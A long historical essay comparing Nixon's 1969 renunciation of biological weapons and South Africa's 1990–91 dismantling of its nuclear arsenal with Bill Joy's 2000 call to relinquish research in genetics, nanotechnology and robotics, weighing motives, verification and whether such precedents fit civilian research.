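# Giving Up Weapons and Giving Up Research Fields: Whether State Renunciation Is a Model for Genetics, Nanotechnology and AI

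## What was proposed in 2000, and on which precedents?

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy asked humanity to give up dangerous lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, including machines as intelligent as people. He called the three fields GNR and his remedy relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. To show that this can be done, he pointed to the United States, which had stopped developing biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same. A government's decision to stop developing or holding a particular kind of weapon is a renunciation, and several governments have made one. It is much less clear whether their experience can guide anyone who wants companies and universities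 to give up civilian research.

Joy was an unlikely person to make the proposal. The journalist Markoff (2000) observed that such warnings had until then typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy had developed an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student at Berkeley. He then helped found the computer maker Sun Microsystems, became its chief scientist and worked on the Java programming language. He also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, as Karin (2000) noted in a reply to the essay.

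Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference and heard him argue that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and reading it convinced Joy that it understated the dangers. By October 1999 he had worked out much of his argument. In a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that month, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), he contrasted weapons that needed large plants or scarce expertise with new technologies that small groups could carry and use. He ended the talk by calling for discussion. He did not propose stopping some of the work, or cite precedents for doing so, until his essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*.

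### What Joy feared

Joy put the danger of self-replication first. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism, microscopic machine or robot that can copy itself may multiply beyond anyone's control. He had worked on computer networking for about 25 years. Runaway copying is a common problem there and at worst takes down a network, but he expected it to do far more damage in the physical world.

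Joy was almost as worried about how little a person would need to cause such harm. Nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, raw materials that were effectively unobtainable and information that governments guarded closely, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. GNR would require no rare materials or large facilities, only knowledge. He therefore wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", which individuals or small groups could cause.

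Joy feared something different in each field. His fear about genetics was fairly narrow. He worried that someone might create, by accident or as an act of war or terror, what he called a White Plague, after a novel about a contagious disease engineered to kill widely but selectively. In nanotechnology, he feared tiny replicators that would outcompete living things and destroy the biosphere. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had first won Joy over to nanotechnology, had himself described this danger, known in the field as the "gray goo" problem. In robotics, Joy expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that might be enough for an intelligent robot, and he saw only a small step from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves and displace people.

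Joy gave no probability of his own, but cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on technologies that people chose not to build, Matthijs Maas judged Joy's understanding of the particular risks to be early and in some ways outdated. But he thought the underlying question of whether people could delay or give up a powerful technology if long-term safety required it was still important and neglected.

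### Why not shields, or space?

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives, so his argument depends heavily on how well he ruled them out. One alternative was to leave Earth. He reported that some serious people proposed colonising the galaxy with self-replicating probes that travel from star to star. If Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were right about how fast technology would advance, the move might have to come by the middle of the twenty-first century. Joy asked who would be responsible for the fate of the people left behind, who would be most of humanity. He also doubted that the emigrants would escape, since they might take their problems with them or meet the same problems later.

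Joy also considered defence as an alternative to leaving Earth. His example of a failed shield was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to defend against Soviet missiles, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed as unworkable. Drexler had proposed a comparable shield for nanotechnology, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a system from attacking the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He reached the same conclusion about shields against genetics and robotics, arguing that nobody could build them in time and that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies.

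Joy argued this last step only briefly. For genetics, he gave no example of a shield that fails or backfires, and he did not discuss vaccines or outbreak monitoring, the obvious defences against an engineered disease. A reader who thinks those defences promising has less reason to accept his claim that relinquishment is "the only realistic alternative".

### The precedents

Joy's "shining example of relinquishment" was the unilateral American abandonment, without preconditions, of the development of biological weapons. Joy did not date the decision or name who made it, but it is the one President Richard Nixon announced in 1969. He added that "we" had embodied the relinquishment of both biological and chemical weapons in two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. His example of unilateral action therefore covers only biological weapons,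 and his precedent for chemical weapons is a treaty among many states.

He also explained why the United States had stopped. These weapons took enormous effort to create, but others could then easily copy them, and they could fall into the hands of rogue nations or terrorist groups. Pursuing them would add to the threats a country faced, so it would be safer not to.

That reasoning carries over to GNR quite well. If the pioneer bears most of the cost and imitators bear little, the pioneer may be helping its enemies, and Joy believed that ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium, can be freely copied. But this reasoning doesn't account for the benefits of research. The United States gave up a means of killing people, while a laboratory that gives up a line of genetics may also give up treatments for disease. Joy himself thought genetic engineering might soon provide treatments and even cures for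 most diseases.

Joy also discussed nuclear weapons, mainly as a warning. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, on which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked, suggested that states hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency, which Joy also called a form of relinquishment. The report led to the Baruch Plan, which the United States put before the United Nations in June 1946 but which was never adopted. Following the historian Richard Rhodes, Joy wrote that the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, had burdened the plan with sanctions, and that Stalin's government would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help to build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies". He conceded that this would be politically hard, since the US Senate had just rejected a treaty to ban nuclear tests. He thought that a cut to 100 nuclear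 weapons worldwide would be considerably easier than abolition and would be enough to end the threat of extinction from them.

The essay and its notes do not mention South Africa, Sweden, Brazil or Argentina, although all four had by then given up nuclear weapons or work that could have led to them. Later writers on technological restraint included such cases. Maas's count, published on Verfassungsblog, is some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. He also cited radiological weapons, weather control and nuclear-powered aircraft, and argued that because people remember little about technologies that nobody built, they underestimate how often restraint happens.

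The longer list supports Joy's case less than its length suggests. Maas found that some governments stopped because a technology looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of infighting or diplomatic haggling. Restraint seems to have come from real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. Nearly all the deliberate abandonments he listed were government projects. Unilateral restraint seems to have been favoured in the past when the path to the finished technology was long and uncertain with no profitable uses on the way, when a single institution was in charge, and when the public was averse to the technology. Maas judged all these conditions to be weaker or absent for AI.

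### The difficulties that Joy admitted

Joy's essay already contains much of the case against the analogy. He wrote that the technologies behind the older weapons were largely military and were developed in government laboratories, while GNR technologies were being developed almost exclusively by companies, for commercial uses and under competitive pressure. Genetic engineering was already well under way as a business. The US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release, and more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn carried genes from other forms of life.

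Joy also did not think anyone could separate the dangerous part of GNR from the rest as easily as with nuclear technology. Both are dual-use, meaning they have peaceful and harmful applications, but Joy thought that in 1945 the commercial and military sides of nuclear technology were reasonably separable. Bomb tests were hard to hide, radioactivity was easy to measure, and governments could keep military research inside national laboratories such as Los Alamos. GNR does not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and given its potential market, he found it hard to imagine governments confining the work to their own laboratories.

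Joy argued that verification becomes harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling relinquished activities from legitimate ones. Enforcement would require a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with inspections in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. He expected strong resistance from people who valued their privacy and firms protecting proprietary information.

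Joy's remedies mainly address this last problem. He wanted transparency, and suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to make it bearable for companies, but did not say what they would be. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal sacrifice. He was responding to an appeal by Hans Bethe, a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project, who had asked all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. Joy also proposed that the American Academy take up the subject alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, meetings on arms control that began in 1957.

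These measures might help expose a company or laboratory that broke an agreement, but they do little to bring an agreement about. Joy did not say what would make up for firms' lost income, or what should happen if a country refused to join. He seems to have recognized this gap. In an interview with Markoff just before publication, he said he doubted whether anyone could restrain commercial development.

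The essay attracted wide attention, including a CNN interview with Joy mentioned by Karin. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, thought that Joy had overlooked the social and institutional brakes on technology. *Weapons and Hope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts Joy's debate with the physicist Freeman Dyson, who objected to avoiding any area of knowledge.

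### Five points of comparison

Joy wrote of knowledge that is "best forgone" and set no date for a review. A moratorium is a smaller commitment, because it is an agreed halt that is temporary or open to review, and those who join one may be able to resume later. Evidence that scientists or companies will accept a moratorium therefore gives weaker support to the claim that they would accept relinquishment as Joy described it.

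For either kind of halt, the comparison between weapons programmes and civilian research depends on five things. The first is incentives. A government that drops a weapon may save money and even gain security, while a company that drops a product may lose the market to a rival. The second is the number of decision-makers. A president could end the American biological weapons programme on his own, but no one person has that power over a field that involves many firms, universities and countries.

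Know-how is harder to assess. Governments can destroy stocks and close plants, but their former weapons scientists still remember what they did. Joy thought that ideas could not be taken back once they were out. If he was right, relinquishment has to come before the discovery, but a later halt could still achieve something if skills fade when nobody practises them. Checking, the fourth point, depends on whether an inspector can tell forbidden work from permitted work when both use the same equipment and people.

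Finally, Joy's proposal is broader than the American precedent. The United States gave up biological weapons but continued biological research, whereas relinquishment, as Joy defined it, extends to knowledge itself. He cannot have meant all of genetics, because he called rice with built-in vitamin A "probably a good thing". He wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" but never listed them.

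## What did the United States give up when it renounced biological weapons?

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make. He kept the country's chemical weapons and its research into defences against biological attack. Joy was right that the United States acted without waiting for other countries, but his account of why it did so fits the declassified record less well.

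### The programme

The American programme began in 1942. Its main laboratories were at Camp Detrick in Maryland, later renamed Fort Detrick. By the end of the Second World War the site had about 250 buildings and 3,500 employees. The Army also had a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and Fort Detrick placed research contracts with universities and private companies.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects and summarises many of the declassified documents. According to a Defense Department memorandum of July 1970, biological research and development cost around $20 million a year. The stocks included 220 pounds of anthrax, 23,000 cartridges of a lethal botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial toxin meant to incapacitate. Biological agents decay, so the Army had to keep replacing them. For example,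 it replaced 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, each year at a cost of $800,000, according to staff of the president's National Security Council.

The programme was small by military standards, but it was not failing. Jonathan Tucker, who also studied Nixon's decision in *A Farewell to Germs*, reviewed a history of the programme in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology). He wrote that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had paid off.

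### The review

Nixon's Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, whose department owned the weapons, asked for a review of chemical and biological warfare policy on 30 April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, agreed and ordered the study on Nixon's behalf on 28 May. A committee of officials from several departments, led by Ronald Spiers of the State Department, carried it out. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the surviving documents, shows that the Defense Department was slow to contribute and that Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October.

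By the end of October, officials had four options for biological weapons. The United States could keep a full capability, including lethal agents; keep only incapacitating agents; hold no weapons but continue research into both attack and defence; or research only defence. Laird's office recommended the last option. The National Security Council staff recorded that all other agencies agreed, but someone then added by hand that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, did not. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, was also in favour, and told Kissinger that a panel of scientific advisers had already recommended renouncing offensive biological warfare and destroying the stocks.

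Scientists outside the government pressed the same case. The most persistent was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who described his part in Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. While working as a government consultant in 1963, he visited Fort Detrick and asked why the Army made anthrax there. His guide answered that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought the Army should stop for exactly that reason, because the United States could afford expensive weapons that most countries could not and so had nothing to gain from introducing a very cheap one.

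Meselson also doubted that a nuclear power would have any use for biological weapons. He testified in a closed session of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the day Laird asked for the review, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later printed part of his testimony as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. He argued that germs take days to make people ill and do no damage to missiles, so a nuclear power that came under biological attack could still retaliate in full. He conceded that biological weapons held certain advantages for poor countries without nuclear weapons.

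In July, Meselson co-chaired a meeting of 29 scientists, lawyers and arms control specialists. The Salk Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences sponsored it, and Slater (1969), the institute's president, sent Kissinger a summary. The participants thought that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. They were also interested in a proposal by James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, for a unilateral ban on the use, manufacture and stockpiling of biological weapons and on research into them.

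The National Security Council met on 18 November, and Nixon made his announcement a week later. Meselson and Kissinger spoke by telephone that evening. According to a White House record of the call, Kissinger said that Meselson's paper had been useful, and that working quietly had made it hard for opponents to mobilise.

### Toxins

The announcement left the status of toxins unclear. A toxin comes from a living thing but, unlike a germ, cannot multiply. DuBridge therefore thought toxins belonged with chemical weapons, which the United States was keeping, and Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff recommended the same classification. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a second review.

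The Defense Department wanted to keep the option of making toxins by chemical synthesis, although it did not yet know how. The Joint Chiefs wanted the freedom to stockpile toxins however they were made, even though they considered only the incapacitating toxin worth developing. Meselson said they disliked the precedent of giving up anything. He and the State Department wanted to renounce all toxins, and in January 1970 he sent Kissinger a paper arguing that the country would lose nothing important by doing so. Nixon agreed, and an order of 20 February ended the military production, stockpiling and retaliatory use of toxins, whether made by bacteria or by chemical synthesis.

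In the interview with Statecraft, Meselson said Kissinger had told him that only one part of the paper mattered to Nixon. That part concerned the president's credibility and quoted a newspaper writer who asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. In fact, Nixon had only promised not to use nerve gas first. The story is weak evidence, since Meselson was recalling at 94 what Kissinger had told him about Nixon. But it is believable that appearances decided the matter, given how little the armed services wanted most of these toxins.

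### What ended and what continued

In the three years after the 1970 decision, the government destroyed its biological stockpile. Laird planned to halve spending on biological research to $10 million a year and to hand the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron 2012), written for the Richard Nixon Foundation, notes that Fort Detrick became a leading centre for cancer research.

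*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put the November decision into effect, confined biological programmes to research and development for defensive purposes, such as immunisation. But it also permitted research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where necessary to decide what defences the country needed. This exception is potentially wide, because testing a vaccine or a detector may require making the agent first. In September 2001, New York Times journalists described secret American experiments of the previous decade and a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially deadlier form of anthrax. Some officials had worried that the work might break the Biological Weapons Convention.

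The United States did not destroy its whole stockpile either. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small store of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, apparently in breach of Nixon's orders.

The November order did not affect civilian microbiology. Nixon addressed it to seven senior members of his administration, and it contained no instructions for universities, hospitals or drug companies. Scientists could still study anthrax as a disease, and former weapons scientists kept their knowledge. Nixon also dropped the term "chemical and biological warfare" and had officials call the biological half "The Biological Research Program", which was a fair description of what remained.

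The United States had therefore renounced a kind of weapon but kept the knowledge behind it. Wiggins's proposal was closer to what Joy later had in mind because it would also have banned research, but Nixon did not adopt that part.

Nixon restricted chemical weapons much less than biological ones. He reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the promise to incapacitating ones. But he kept a stock of about 30,000 tons of chemical agent for retaliation, and he exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Wampler wrote that Nixon also ended all offensive chemical programmes, but the order does not support this.

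### Was Joy right about the motive?

Joy believed that the United States gave up biological weapons because they took great effort to create but were easy for others to copy. The closest argument in the record is Meselson's about a cheap strategic weapon, and Tucker also gave weight to the fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb". But Meselson's argument does not depend on the weapons being costly to invent, because he objected to anything that would make mass killing affordable, whoever had paid for the research.

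The National Security Council staff's case for giving up biological weapons was mainly military. The weapons were unreliable, hard to control and too slow to be useful in retaliation. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant. The staff also thought that the United States was unlikely to detect a secret attack or the attackers, and so could do little beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. They noted that the agents were relatively inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could produce them, but they did not argue that American research would help other countries catch up.

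Politics mattered too, since the staff judged that keeping a biological capability would do political damage ranging from high to unacceptable. The war in Vietnam had made chemical and biological weapons a public issue, and much of the anger was about chemicals. Critics objected to tear gas and herbicides, and in March 1968 some 6,000 sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after an aircraft tested a nerve gas spray. Congress was already restricting the transport, open-air testing, procurement and disposal of chemical and biological agents through a law of 19 November 1969, described in the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of United States Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970). Giving up biological weapons may have been an easy way for Nixon to answer critics without giving up the chemicals that most of them were complaining about.

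The United States also had diplomatic reasons for renouncing biological weapons. In August 1969 Britain had presented a draft treaty against biological warfare, which the United States could support only by limiting itself to defensive research. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled. State Department historians add that the announcement was meant to prepare the way for the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

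Nobody can rank these motives with much confidence, partly because neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, but Nixon's choice to keep chemical weapons helps. He considered both kinds of weapon in the same review, under the same public pressure. Other countries could copy chemical weapons too, and Slater told Kissinger that they were as easy to produce as most ordinary munitions. The main difference seems to have been military. Officials generally agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than American ones, and the Defense Department wanted to be able to reply in kind. If the danger of copying had been enough to persuade Nixon, he should have given up nerve gas as well. That danger probably strengthened a case that rested on biological weapons having little military value.

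### How hard was it to stop?

Few technologies could be easier to give up than biological weapons. The government owned and funded them, so Nixon needed no one else's consent to end the programme. The agents decayed, so the stocks would have shrunk without yearly spending, and officials had already suspended replacement during the review. Universities and companies with Army contracts may have lost some income, but they had no customers for biological weapons. The laboratories could move to medical research. The country also still had nuclear weapons, which could do anything a strategic biological weapon was supposed to do, faster and more reliably.

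Even so, Nixon gave up weapons he had good reason to think would work, and he asked for nothing in return. His advisers admitted that their intelligence on foreign biological programmes was very limited, so he could not have known what the Soviet Union was keeping. This case counts against the claim that governments never disarm before their rivals do.

Nixon probably accepted the risk of being wrong about the Soviet Union because, if it kept its biological weapons and used them, the United States could respond with nuclear ones. Wiggins's proposal had explicitly reserved the right to retaliate by other means. The decision is therefore good evidence that a state will stop first when it has little to lose from a rival that carries on, but much weaker evidence about technologies for which the state has no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the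 Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. Wampler thought that revelations about the CIA's hidden store had probably helped to motivate the Soviet effort by adding to suspicions that the Americans had never stopped.

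## Why did South Africa dismantle its nuclear weapons?

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and took them apart in 1990 and 1991, whereas the United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) described South Africa as the only state to have dismantled a nuclear arsenal it had built itself, and no other state has done so since.

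Much of the history comes from people who ran the programme. The main official account is by Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling. David Albright's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report for the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), adds interviews with engineers and visits to the sites.

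### From mining explosives to a bomb

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 3 per cent for a power station and preferably to more than 90 per cent for a weapon. South Africa mined uranium and had developed its own enrichment process, which Prime Minister B. J. Vorster announced in July 1970 as a peaceful technology. The pilot plant, the Y Plant, produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. ISIS estimated that the plant produced about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched above 80 per cent before it closed.

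In 1971, while the United States was developing nuclear explosives for peaceful uses, South Africa's minister of mines approved secret research into doing the same. In 1974 Vorster approved the development of a device and a test site, and the country then dug two shafts in the Kalahari Desert. Soviet intelligence noticed the preparations in August 1977 and alerted the United States. The government abandoned the site under heavy diplomatic pressure, before the Y Plant had made enough uranium for a real nuclear test.

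Officials disagree about when this became a weapons programme. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), President F. W. de Klerk, who ended the programme, dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, whereas Stumpf wrote that the work was officially peaceful until about 1977. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' chronology, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, cites an American intelligence report that put the start in 1973. South African officials gave the Cuban military build-up in neighbouring Angola, which began only in 1975, as a main reason for wanting nuclear weapons. If de Klerk's date is right, the build-up may have sustained the programme but did not start it.

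### Six weapons and a plan to reveal them

In 1979 the government gave the design and construction of the weapons to Armscor, the state arms company. The atomic energy agency continued to supply the uranium and theoretical advice. Armscor's factory, known as Circle, opened in 1981 inside a vehicle testing ground, behind a sign that read "Workshop". It employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, of whom only 20 built the devices. By 1989 it had 300 staff, about half of whom worked directly on weapons.

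South Africa's weapons used a simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another so that together they are large enough to explode. Each device weighed about a tonne and contained an estimated 55 kilograms of this uranium. The atomic energy agency had built one that could not be delivered to a target, and Armscor did not complete a model that met its own standards until August 1987. When the programme ended, there were six devices and the core of a seventh. At 55 kilograms each, the seven cores held about 385 kilograms, nearly all the weapons uranium the Y Plant had made.

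Stumpf put the total cost at less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates. Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, gave an official estimate of 750 million rand, less than half a per cent of the defence budget. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule, suspected that the government had hidden millions more.

According to Stumpf, the head of government approved a strategy for the weapons in April 1978. In the first phase, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny having them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States or other powers, hoping they would intervene. If they did not, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one underground. South Africa never went beyond the first phase.

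Stumpf insisted that the government never intended to use the weapons in battle. Babbage, drawing on Liberman's interviews, described a harsher strategy that an Armscor working group drew up and the government approved in 1986 or 1987. South Africa would conduct an underground test, then explode a weapon over the ocean, and finally threaten to use one on the battlefield. So the official description of the arsenal as purely political is probably too mild.

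### How the programme ended

De Klerk became president in September 1989 and within two weeks appointed a committee on the future of the weapons. By November it had recommended scrapping them. The Y Plant closed on 1 February 1990, and on 26 February de Klerk signed the order to begin dismantling, which the Wilson Center lists as *Republic of South Africa, 'Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons'* (1990). Officials from the AEC, Armscor and the armed forces supervised the work under Stumpf, and a retired professor of nuclear physics audited it.

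Armscor's engineers began dismantling the first weapon in July 1990. They melted down the uranium and sent it by road at night to the AEC's research centre at Pelindaba. At first soldiers guarded the route, but Armscor withdrew them when people living nearby became curious.

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and they accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The last of the weapons uranium reached South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) only in early September, after the country had joined the treaty but ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect.

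The government still kept the weapons secret. The treaty did not require disclosure, and Stumpf told ISIS that officials feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. But IAEA inspectors soon grew suspicious of the large stock of weapon-grade metal that South Africa had declared, and the ANC accused the government of hiding more. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), a brief written the next day, interpreted his speech as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad.

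### How inspectors checked

Inspectors could easily weigh the uranium that South Africa had declared, but it was much harder to show that there was no more. To do that, they had to work out how much the Y Plant should have produced. The calculation is simple in principle, because all the uranium-235 that entered the plant must be in the enriched product or the depleted waste, unless it escaped as gas or stayed in the equipment. If the declared product, waste and losses add up to less uranium-235 than went in, some of the product is missing.

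The difficulty was accounting for the uranium-235 in the waste, which filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more of it than the highly enriched uranium did. Because depleted uranium has little value, nobody had mixed the contents evenly or analysed them accurately enough for safeguards. If the cylinders held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 (an invented figure), a 5 per cent error would be 50 kilograms, roughly the amount in one South African weapon.

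The inspectors therefore compared the plant's operating records with its declared output. This took 21 months, and in September 1993 the IAEA's General Conference accepted the result. The agency also confirmed that South Africa had destroyed the weapons hardware and supervised the destruction of the test shafts.

The check relied on South Africa's cooperation. Stumpf described a standing invitation for inspectors to visit any place at any time, within reason. But before the disclosure, the government did not volunteer everything. The IAEA learned from Western intelligence about a building at Pelindaba where scientists had tested a weapon core, and South Africa let inspectors in when they asked. By the time of de Klerk's speech, officials had shredded most of the classified weapons documents. That helped keep the designs from spreading, but must have made it harder for outsiders to establish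 how far the designers had got.

### Competing explanations

De Klerk said South Africa dismantled its weapons because the danger had passed. The fighting in Angola stopped in August 1988. In December, South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed that 50,000 Cuban troops would withdraw and that Namibia, which South Africa had ruled, would become independent. The Cold War was also ending. He thought the weapons were now unnecessary and an obstacle to better foreign relations.

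Armscor's actions in 1988 support him. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, found that Armscor built a shed over one of the Kalahari shafts and reopened the shaft that September and October, after the ceasefire but before anyone knew whether peace would last. The government apparently wanted to be able to test a weapon if the war resumed. Stumpf dated this work to 1987, as Armscor had at first, but Cuban forces were still in Angola in both years.

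The end of the Soviet threat does not explain why South Africa gave up every weapon. Babbage cited Liberman's point that keeping a few would not have endangered the country. She also noted that the political scientists William Long and Suzette Grillot argued that the real danger to the government was revolt at home, against which nuclear weapons were useless. That may help explain why the weapons were easy to abandon, but it makes the end of the Soviet threat a weaker explanation.

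South Africa's wish to end its isolation better explains why it dismantled all its weapons, since it could not honestly join the treaty while keeping even one. It had lost its seat on the IAEA's board in 1977, and the United States had stopped supplying it with reactor fuel. After South Africa joined the treaty, the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions, and South Africa returned to the IAEA's General Conference after a 12-year absence. The summary of *Letter from South African President De Klerk to President Bush* (1990) shows that De Klerk was already discussing accession with the American president in the summer of 1990.

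But the government had shown little interest in the same rewards while apartheid lasted. Stumpf wrote that it had expected to gain nothing from the treaty without political reform at home. He also argued that by refusing to deliver fuel, the United States had pushed South Africa towards the bomb and lost what influence it had. Stumpf's agency was a target of those sanctions, so he had a motive to blame them. Pabian, who worked at an American weapons laboratory, agreed that sanctions seemed to have hardened South Africa's determination. But he thought that wider economic sanctions against apartheid had helped bring about the reform that made disarmament possible.

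Babbage preferred another explanation, that the white government did not want a black majority government to inherit the weapons. She drew on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies sign binding human rights treaties partly to limit what later governments can do, and argued that de Klerk used the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the same way. Pabian also thought that the government must have worried about a "nuclear inheritance", and reported that one South African official had linked joining the treaty to concern about the future.

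This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Pabian wrote that the government had never officially admitted such a fear. Press reports that an ANC government might pass uranium to Libya or Iran date from late 1992, nearly three years after the order. According to Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*, the ANC said it opposed possessing nuclear weapons. De Klerk also left the weapons uranium in the country, and the next government inherited it. Safeguards meant a successor could not divert it without breaking an international agreement, which fits Babbage's argument. But a government mainly afraid of its successor might have been expected to get rid of the uranium too.

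Cost explains less of the decision. In the programme's last years, Armscor spent about 20 to 25 million rand (around $6 million to $7 million) a year running it. An AEC official told ISIS that de Klerk's predecessor, P. W. Botha, had limited the programme to seven weapons in 1985 because he saw that costs could rise steeply. Cost may therefore be why the arsenal stayed small, but by 1989 the government had already paid for a new weapons plant, and closing it saved little.

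The change of president probably mattered more. Botha did not stop the programme when the Angolan agreement removed the main outside threat, although he had a stroke the following month and so had little time to act. De Klerk began to end it almost as soon as he took office. In his memoirs, which Babbage quoted, he wondered whether the weapons had ever made sense. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, criticised Liberman for leaving political psychology out of his explanation. Liberman found partial support for explanations based on security, bureaucratic politics and economic incentives, and concluded that politicians had been decisive.

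The order of events suggests that peace in Angola made the weapons dispensable and that de Klerk's wider reforms gave South Africa something to gain by giving them up. Fear of a successor government inheriting the weapons may have added urgency. It is hard to say whether any one of these would have been enough.

### Why it could happen so quickly

The Y Plant closed less than five months after de Klerk's election. He could move that fast because very few people had a say. The head of government controlled the programme directly, and ministers knew about it only if they needed to. De Klerk already knew because he had once been the minister responsible for atomic energy. To bring both halves of a weapon out of the vault, the head of government and three ministers each had to enter part of a code.

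Secrecy also kept voters from objecting to the loss of the weapons, and even the armed forces had had little influence over them. *The end of the cold war in Southern Africa* cites a foreign ministry memorandum of September 1988 on the concerns that the agencies involved, Armscor and the AEC, had about joining the treaty. But both belonged to the state, and once the president had decided, their officials helped carry out the order. The secrecy also made the government harder to believe afterwards, and the ANC kept questioning its account even after the disclosure.

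### What South Africa kept

De Klerk gave up the weapons but kept almost all of the civilian nuclear programme. The SAFARI-1 research reactor and the Koeberg nuclear power station kept running. A larger enrichment plant that supplied Koeberg ran until March 1995, when the AEC closed it because it could not compete in an oversupplied market. The AEC also began work in the old Y Plant building on enriching uranium with lasers, under safeguards and only to the low levels that power stations need.

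The government also kept the uranium from the weapons. De Klerk called the enrichment technology and the material it had produced an important asset, and planned to use the weapons uranium to make medical isotopes in SAFARI-1. ISIS reported preliminary estimates that the same uranium would have been enough for 14 weapons of a more efficient design. South Africa therefore retained considerable latency, the ability to build a weapon without having decided to do so. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* describes the remaining capabilities as a possible source of nuclear exports and a target for anyone seeking nuclear material. These capabilities have also caused friction with the United States. In the Center for Public Integrity's *South African who attacked a nuclear plant is a hero*, the historian Gabrielle Hecht said that South Africa gives nuclear security a lower priority than the energy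 and income it hopes to gain from nuclear power, which might involve enriched uranium.

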